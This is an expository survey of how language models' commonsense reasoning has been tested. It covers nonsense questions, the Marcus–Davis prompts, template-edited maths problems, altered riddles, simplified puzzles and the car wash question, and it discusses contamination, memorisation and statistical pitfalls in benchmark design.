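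A commenter objected that the instruction made the task much easier. Suppose GPT-3 starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense. By Bayes' rule, raising that chance to 80 percent takes evidence that is about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. If the instruction has already raised the chance to one in three, the evidence only has to be eight times more likely. A crude sign, such as words from unrelated subjects in the same sentence, might be eight times more likely in a nonsense question, but hardly 40,000 times. On this view, Hofstadter and Bender's version tests understanding better, because only a firm grasp of bridges and Egypt could overcome such a strong expectation that questions make sense.

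Another commenter tried sensible questions with obscure answers. Under the same instruction, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, or how large the writer Lysander Spooner's childhood home was. It seemed to be treating questions it could not answer as nonsense. When the commenter added "don't know" as a third option, GPT-3 gave that reply to both questions, and also to one about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa, which does not exist. A further commenter used different sampling settings and got much better answers to many of the same questions. Because the results were so sensitive to wording and settings, neither the original failures nor the successes under the new instruction show clearly what GPT-3 had learned.

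One of the questions was less absurd than it looked. In 2015, a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the tunnel under the Channel in about 11 hours. GPT-3's answer was still wrong, but it would also have been a mistake to answer that nobody can cross the Channel on foot.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and a commenter soon reported that it correctly answered Hofstadter and Bender's questions without any special instruction. Hofstadter later changed his mind about deep learning in general, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*.

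### The Marcus and Davis questions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper on the schemas' defeat, had been testing language models with simple prompts since GPT-2. In January 2020 he published a list of prompts that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-2's output gave the total of two trophies plus one more as five, and said that someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus called the results a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

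That August, he and Davis published a similar critique of GPT-3. They gave it the beginnings of short stories and judged how it continued them. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis argued that when someone in a text sniffs a drink and can't smell it, the drink usually turns out to be poisoned, and that GPT-3 followed this pattern even though grape juice is harmless.

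Marcus and Davis's full set had about 80 prompts, most of which they ran at two settings. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 of 157 tests. That score doesn't measure how often the model failed in general, because they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had dropped those that a text game based on GPT-3 handled reasonably.

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that this kind of criticism follows a cycle. A critic shows that a model fails at trivial tasks and concludes that the tasks require real intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then solves them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marked them. It also correctly answered four or five of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

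Alexander thought the prompts caused some of the remaining failures. The new model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", although most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. But an American seldom tells other Americans, in English, that he is fluent in English. When Alexander asked instead for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model output "English".

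In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied by running their whole set on the newer version. The success rate rose from 45 to 50 percent. They found fewer bizarre answers but also some new errors. For example, when two of six frogs left a log and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the 2022 version answered five. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old version failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline.

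Retesting only the questions a model got wrong can make it seem to improve even if nothing has changed. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each run. If a tester collects its failures and asks those questions again, the model will get about half of them right, which looks like a jump from zero to 50 percent. Using the full set avoids this problem, but with only 80 and 157 tests, a difference of five percentage points could easily arise by chance.

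The marking was also open to doubt. In one of Davis and Marcus's stories, a restaurant serves cold tomato soup without a spoon. GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, or for a fork or straw if there were no spoons. Davis and Marcus marked this as a failure because of the fork. More lenient marking would have raised the newer version's score, though it might have raised the older version's too.

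OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that the model correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post. The prompts had been public for months, so examples or corrections of them could have entered its training data. The report also found that GPT-4 did just as well on reworded versions of a couple of the prompts.

| Tester | Prompts | Model | Right |
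|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Marcus | About 80, mostly run twice | GPT-3, 2020 | 71 of 157 |
| Davis and Marcus | 80 from the same set | GPT-3, 2022 | 40 of 80 |
| Alexander | Failures of GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2022 | 5 to 7 of 9 |
| Alexander | Failures of GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 | 4.5 of 6 |
| LessWrong poster | The 15 prompts in Alexander's post | GPT-4, 2023 | 15 of 15 |

### What the failures were supposed to show

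Marcus did not dispute that newer models handled many of the old examples. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he wrote that the important question was whether the general kinds of failure persisted, such as errors in physical, social or causal reasoning, not whether particular prompts still produced them. He thought larger models had more text to match but still lacked a working model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many such failures in GPT-4 within a day.

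Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he also expected them to find failures, but he disagreed about what the failures would show. GPT-3 had about 100 billion weights to GPT-2's one billion, and did better. He did not think GPT-3's mistakes were evidence that an even larger model would make them too. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, while GPT-3 got 63 percent. One child is a small sample, but the result fits his point that a mind can make absurd errors without lacking some special faculty that would prevent them. He thought it 66 percent likely that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old on such questions.

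Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had attributed to him the claim that the failures *prove* purely statistical AI is a dead end. Without the word "prove", the two positions are closer, and both allow for better models that still fail sometimes. They differ on whether the remaining failures share a cause that more data and larger networks will not remove, and a list of one model's failures cannot settle that. One reader of the GPT-4 post suggested a more useful test. If whole classes of problem remain hard, someone should be able to use them to build a benchmark that successive models keep failing.

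### The bet on pictures

The wager in the title of *My Bet* was about images, not text. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often put the right objects in a picture but combined them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor argued that solving this would take an actual model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 an image model would get at least three of five such prompts exactly right, with ten attempts at each.

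Alexander claimed victory after only three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Outside graders accepted the pictures for one of the five prompts, because the bell was not clearly on the llama's tail and a red basketball looked orange. In January 2024, DALL-E 3 got two prompts right. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five right on its first attempts, and the judge agreed Alexander had won.

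In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander took the result to support his view that understanding is a matter of degree. In his view, a system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and we call it understanding when the patterns are as deep as the ones people use. He also reported that the same model could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

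In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but disputed that the model had mastered the skill. The prompts had been public for three years, and developers can train a model on variations of any known problem. He asked ChatGPT 4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row, with errors such as giving the person two arms and the bear two heads.

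People almost never have to draw a five-legged dog, so the prompt is unfamiliar in the way that Levesque's crocodile was. But it also combines several unusual features, as Alexander's fox does, so an error could come from either the number of details or their strangeness. Testing each feature alone and then in combination would help separate the two causes. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

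## Small edits to familiar problems

To separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty, testers can take a problem that models already solve and make it less familiar but no harder. McCoy and colleagues, for example, compared shift ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12. If accuracy falls after such an edit, the model's success on the original depended partly on familiarity.

This conclusion holds only if the edit left the difficulty unchanged, the edited question still has a clear answer, and the drop in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. Even then, the drop does not show that a model can only repeat memorized answers. A model that solves 90 percent of the originals and 80 percent of the edited versions must have some method that works on problems it has not seen.

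### Alice's brothers and sisters

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and someone asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) turned this question into a template with N brothers and M sisters. The answer is always M + 1, so changing the numbers doesn't change the method or the difficulty. They made four versions with numbers up to seven and asked each model every version at least 30 times.

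GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. Its average of 48 percent over the four versions doesn't show this difference. GPT-4 had 60 attempts at each version with each type of prompt. A model that was right half the time on every version would score between 37 and 63 percent in about 95 of 100 sets of 60 attempts, so chance cannot explain the gap. The gap remained when the prompt asked the model to think carefully. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged more than 40 percent, and many other models almost never gave the right answer.

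The team used control questions to test whether some basic step was causing the failures. The controls began the same way but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M) or how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had failed almost every version of the original did well on these, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and takes the same addition. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. The right answer was no rarer in the original than in the controls, so a preference for common numbers, like the one GPT-4 showed when counting letters, cannot be the whole explanation. The original also requires looking at the family from the brother's point of view, but that step is the same in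 all four versions, and the results do not explain why some numbers made it easier.

The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, got nearly every version right and also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a new, very similar problem that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published problem had entered the model's training data. To show that training on the problem could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples from the template. Llama's accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most versions of the original, but remained poor on the problem with both names. The experiment makes their suspicion plausible, although one month left little time for the problem to reach Claude's training data.

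Reasoning models did better, but the performance of many was still uneven. The team tested them on a version about male and female friends, which was less likely to be in their training data. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 percent and o1-mini 53 percent. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on a DeepSeek model's written reasoning averaged 0.3 percent, even though it scored 94 percent on MATH-500, a test of much harder mathematics. But o3-mini and o1-preview averaged more than 70 percent over this version and two harder ones, and their scores varied little when the numbers changed. The team could not rule out contamination for those two, and acknowledged that changing the numbers a handful of times in a few templates is a narrow basis for a general claim.

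### Fifty versions of each school problem

Templates can also turn an existing test into many new ones. GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, so some of them may well have entered models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 of these problems and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

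Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new tests. The drop was clear for models such as Gemma 2 9B and negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models' training data included the original questions. They also hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

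They pointed to the spread among the new tests as well. Gemma 2 9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points. But with only 100 questions per test, some spread is inevitable. If a model has an 80 percent chance of being right on each question, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

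or 4 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart. The reported spread is no larger than ordinary scattered errors would produce.

The drop from the original questions needs similar care, because it depends on a single set of 100 questions, and 50 versions of one template are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all with open weights and fewer than 30 billion of them. They used a statistical model that allows for the shared templates:

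log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · V + u.

Here p is the chance of a right answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate adjustment for each template, since some problems are easier than others. The coefficient b measures the effect of using a new version. To see how much b depended on the choice of templates, the team recalculated it on 2,000 random resamples of the templates. The effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models, and about one in 20 would pass that test by chance.

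The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges similar. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, so that each extra digit adds about one. When they controlled for this total, the effect of using a new version was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

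A drop that falls short of significance may still be real, and 21 of 25 models did better on the original questions than on their replacements. This doesn't show that the models had seen the originals before, because they all answered the same 100. If those were slightly easier than the replacements, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had seen them.

The best-known result in GSM-Symbolic came from a different edit, adding a clause with a number that does not affect the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95 to 63 percent, and some models' accuracy fell much further. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the clauses for the new test. At first, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. But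 in many of the new questions, a solver could reasonably have used the added number. One clause mentioned that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which left two prices to choose from.

GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose extra clause it judged ambiguous or relevant, leaving 117 of 945. On these, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Ambiguity may therefore explain much of the original drop. But a clause that misleads one language model may also seem ambiguous to another, so the filter could have removed the questions that models find hardest. Claude Opus audited the questions more leniently, keeping 36 percent compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent, and accuracy on those did not drop significantly either, although the two auditors often disagreed.

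### Changed rules and reworded logic

An edit can also change a rule of the task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), a precursor to the later tests, tested models this way, for example by having them add in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100, because each column carries at nine. The procedure is otherwise the same, but almost all addition in ordinary text is in base 10. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret here than in the sibling problem, since people used to base 10 would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9.

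Other edits change a question's wording but not its answer. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) introduced LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 questions about formal logic, family relations, number series and directions. They compared ordinary questions with reworded versions that were meant to be logically equivalent. On the formal logic questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98 to 56 percent and o4-mini's from 92 to 68 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran without reasoning, fell only from 82 to 69 percent. But on the other three tasks, it usually lost a larger share of its accuracy than the two reasoning models did.

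Many of these edits made the questions harder as well as less familiar. Direction puzzles gained detours that cancel out, and a 32-character code replaced each number in some number series. In one family puzzle, "the brother of B" became "the sister-in-law's husband of B". That husband need not be B's brother, because B's sister-in-law may be the sister of B's wife.

Even in the paper's example for formal logic, the two versions are not quite equivalent. The simple version states that humans are mammals. The reworded version states that it is false that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. An "if" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the reworded version also asserts that something is not an animal.

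Two undergraduates averaged up to 99 percent on both forms of the questions, so people could answer the reworded ones. But the extra steps in the rewording may account for some of the models' errors, and Borah and colleagues did not measure how many.

### Riddles with the trick removed

If an edit makes a problem easier, extra difficulty cannot explain a fall in accuracy. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is edited so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday.

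In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one altered riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. They asked nine models each of the 60 questions, original and altered, ten times, requesting one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults three real riddles and three altered ones each, in random order.

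The models averaged 84.9 percent on the real riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5 percent on them and 50.5 percent on the real ones. Over both kinds combined, the models scored 68 percent and people 66 percent. A single total would have hidden the contrast, which is one reason to score the two versions as a pair. The table also shows how many of the 30 real riddles each model could complete almost word for word.

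| Model | Riddles recalled | Right on real riddles | Right on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
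| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8 percent relied on a trick or an unusual reading that the question did not need. People's mistakes on real riddles were more mixed, with 57.6 percent coming from taking the question literally. The team dropped only 8 of 600 answers because the person already knew the riddle, so the human score on real riddles mostly reflects people solving them from scratch.

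Some altered riddles have more than one sensible answer. For example, the cowboy who leaves on Monday could still have a horse called Sunday. The figures above count such answers as correct. Under the stricter marking that Fascendini and colleagues had planned in advance, people scored 36.7 percent on real riddles and 77.4 percent on altered ones, and the models still did much worse on the altered ones.

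A question worded like a riddle usually has a trick, so one could argue that it was reasonable for the models to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular question needed a trick. But the comparison with people is not quite even, because a person who had just seen a question without a trick had reason to expect another, whereas the models received each question separately.

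### How recall helped and hurt

The team measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40 percent of the words of a real riddle and asking it to continue the text exactly. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words it shared, in the same order, with the rest of the riddle, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but none could complete certain others.

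Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the real ones, but this could be because stronger models are better at both. The team therefore also compared individual riddles, adjusting for each model's ability and each riddle's difficulty. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the real riddle and by 0.76 on its altered version. If accuracy started at 50 percent, this would raise it to 59 percent on the real riddle and lower it to 43 percent on the altered one.

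General ability should help with both the original and the edited version, so it cannot easily explain effects in opposite directions. A stored answer can explain them, because it is right for the original and wrong after the edit. But a model that recalls the original can still avoid the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got 86 percent of the altered ones right.

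Fascendini and colleagues report that they did not use reasoning mode with any model, and that they switched it off for Qwen3.5 because its responses took too long. The scores therefore describe models that answer almost at once. A model that first wrote out the days of the week might notice that the cowboy's dates already add up. Nobody appears to have published a test of these riddle pairs with reasoning mode on, but similar tests have included reasoning models.

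### Simplified puzzles and reasoning models

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) edits 97 well-known puzzles to make their answers obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons cannot all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must be zero too. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of three. The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which equals the number of yellow ones,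 so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

On the full set, o3 fell from 88 percent on the originals to 74 percent on the simplified puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94 to 63 percent, and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, from 75 to 20 percent. For 64 puzzles with short answers, the team also moved the simplified problem to a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams when they meet.

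| Model | Original puzzle | Simplified puzzle | Simplified, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better in the new setting, although the logic was the same, which suggests that resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the errors. The effect was smaller for o3, whose accuracy on these 64 puzzles did not fall after the simplification. Even right answers sometimes included reasoning from the original puzzle. For the chameleons, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it argued from remainders after division by three, as in the old proof, and never mentioned that the purple and yellow ones could pair off.

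*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) also found an advantage for reasoning models. On 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, o3 got 59.7 percent right and GPT-4o got 29.5 percent. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4 percent and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3 percent. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't isolate what reasoning contributes. Some of the altered puzzles also contain a new trick, such as one in which a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, apparently because it is bald.

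Written reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an edited version of the Fibonacci rabbit problem. Each pair of rabbits normally produces another pair every month, but in the edited version the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without reasoning gave that answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but rejected it as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and calculated the usual growth.

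## The car wash question and the pull of an obvious cue

The altered riddles misled models because they resembled famous ones. An everyday question can also mislead a model if it contains a detail that usually goes with one answer. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

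The short distance is the *cue*, the prominent detail that suggests an answer. The need to bring the car is the *constraint*, the unstated fact that can make that answer wrong. Going by distance alone is a shortcut that works for most errands 50 metres away but fails when the car has to be there.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

Within days, Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, ran a larger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each of the 53 models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 models correctly chose driving. Opper then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times. Another 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet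 4.5, were never right.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's reliability. A model with a 75 percent chance of being right on each run would get all ten right about 6 percent of the time. A model with a 5 percent chance would get none right about 60 percent of the time.

Models sometimes gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to the constraint. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

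In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the failures typically came from smaller models or from models with reasoning switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice, while the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right.

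The polling company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5 percent chose driving. Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5's seven out of ten, but the two figures measure different things because GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question, whereas each person answered once. The human figure could come from a majority who would always be right and a minority who misread the question or clicked without thinking. Either way, some people also get this question wrong.

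### From 10 metres to 100 kilometres

A count of right answers doesn't show how strongly a model leans towards one of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore measured the probabilities behind the answers. They used seven models with open weights, added the word "Final:" after the question, and calculated the score

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive),

where p is the probability the model gives to each word as its answer. A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. Each step of 2.3 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by ten.

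With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, meaning walking was nine times as likely as driving, to 13.8, meaning it was about a million times as likely. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving, with an average score of −2.4. The results were similar for trips to fill the tank and to replace a flat tyre. Across all three errands, the other six models got 9 of 108 prompts right.

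The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is right if the shop is near and driving is right if it is far. Driving to the car wash is right at every distance, so its score would always stay below zero if the constraint determined the decision.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | First distance at which the model favours driving to the car wash |
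|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

In every model, the car wash score fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee score did. Li and colleagues summarise the relation as

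s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a negative number that represents the effect of the constraint. For Qwen3.5-27B, the constraint lowers the score at 10 metres from 6.1 to 2.4, which still leaves walking 11 times as likely as driving. The model favours driving only when the car wash is so far away that the cue has weakened. The constraint therefore shifts the decision without fixing it.

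GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, but Li and colleagues argue that it worked the same way as the other models. It only weakly favoured walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer.

This argument is less conclusive than the results for the other six models. A person who understands the constraint might also be more certain about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres, because at 100 kilometres there are two reasons to drive. So a falling score doesn't show that a model has missed the constraint, though a score above zero does. The correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves are also weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that fall with distance tend to be correlated. And the shift is only roughly constant, since for Qwen3-8B it is −8.8 at 10 metres but −4.9 on average.

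The method also measured the probabilities immediately after the question, before the models could reason in writing. The curves therefore show a model's initial preference, which written reasoning might reverse.

### Other errands with an unstated condition

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday scenarios, each with a tempting cue and an unstated constraint. They tested 14 models on these scenarios, allowing free-form answers. The models were right 84 percent of the time on average, but accuracy varied with the kind of constraint.

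| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The place has to offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| The method has to be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition has to hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

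The first kind was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Accuracy on it ranged from 29 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 91 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70 percent with a strong cue to 84 percent with a weak one.

In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) found a similar weakness using a broader set of 100 short questions in 20 categories. One category contains questions like the car wash one. For example, someone who needs a boat repaired asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The eight Claude and GPT models tested averaged 40 percent accuracy in this category, which tied for the lowest of the 20, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got every question in it wrong. Across all 100 questions, accuracy ranged from 39.7 percent for those two models to 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

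Reasoning raised the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three points. Tang also reports that it lowered accuracy in some categories by 20 points or more and calls this an "overthinking paradox". But each category has only five questions. The paper mentions ten runs per question, yet its total of 300 responses per model implies three. That would make 15 answers per category, so a 20-point drop would be a difference of three answers.

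BrainBench also has no formal human baseline, although its questions are supposed to be trivial for people. A baseline would be useful for the boat question, because people might reject the intended answer on the grounds that a boat in need of repair may not be able to sail. Opper's poll is another reason not to assume that nearly everyone would give the intended answer.

### Why a cautious model looks better than it is

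"Drive" is the right answer to the car wash question, but it is weak evidence that a model accounts for the need to have the car there, because a model that recommends driving for every errand would also get it right. A tester can tell the two apart by asking about someone who is going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The car no longer has to be there, so a model that accounts for this should recommend walking, while one that always recommends driving would give the same answer as before.

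Li and colleagues used this idea to build CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, the object to move is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp, which is not. Five people judged each version. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed that answer. The two versions differed in length by at most two words. Only 4 of 100 pairs in the team's earlier set of rewrites were this closely matched.

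The score for a model is

S = P(cautious answer when the constraint holds) − P(cautious answer when it is removed),

where the cautious answer is the one the constraint requires, such as driving to the car wash. A model that always adapts its answer scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always gives the cautious answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that never gives it. Claude Opus 4.6 always gave the cautious answer when the constraint held, but also gave it 18 percent of the time when the constraint was absent, so its score is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

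To compare S with ordinary accuracy, let A be the first probability and R the second. Average accuracy over both versions is

(A + (1 − R)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2,

and accuracy on the original questions alone, which is A, exceeds this by

(R − (1 − A)) / 2.

Here R is the rate at which the model applies a constraint that isn't there, and 1 − A is the rate at which it misses a constraint that is there. Accuracy on the original questions therefore overstates a model's performance if the model makes the first mistake more often than the second. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 100 percent on the original questions and 91 percent on the pairs, an excess of (0.18 − 0) / 2, or 9 percentage points.

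The table gives the results from July 2026. The last column covers the 16 scenarios of the car wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination.

| Model | Cautious answer, constraint holds | Cautious answer, constraint removed | S | Right on car wash type, constraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 100% |
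| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 28% |

All ten models applied a constraint that was absent more often than they missed one that was present, so accuracy on the original questions overstated every model's ability. The rankings also differed, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from first on the original questions to fourth on S and DeepSeek R1 rising from fifth to second.

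The people who judged the scenarios scored 0.87, about the same as the best model. That score is probably too high for people in general, because the team kept only scenarios on which the judges mostly agreed.

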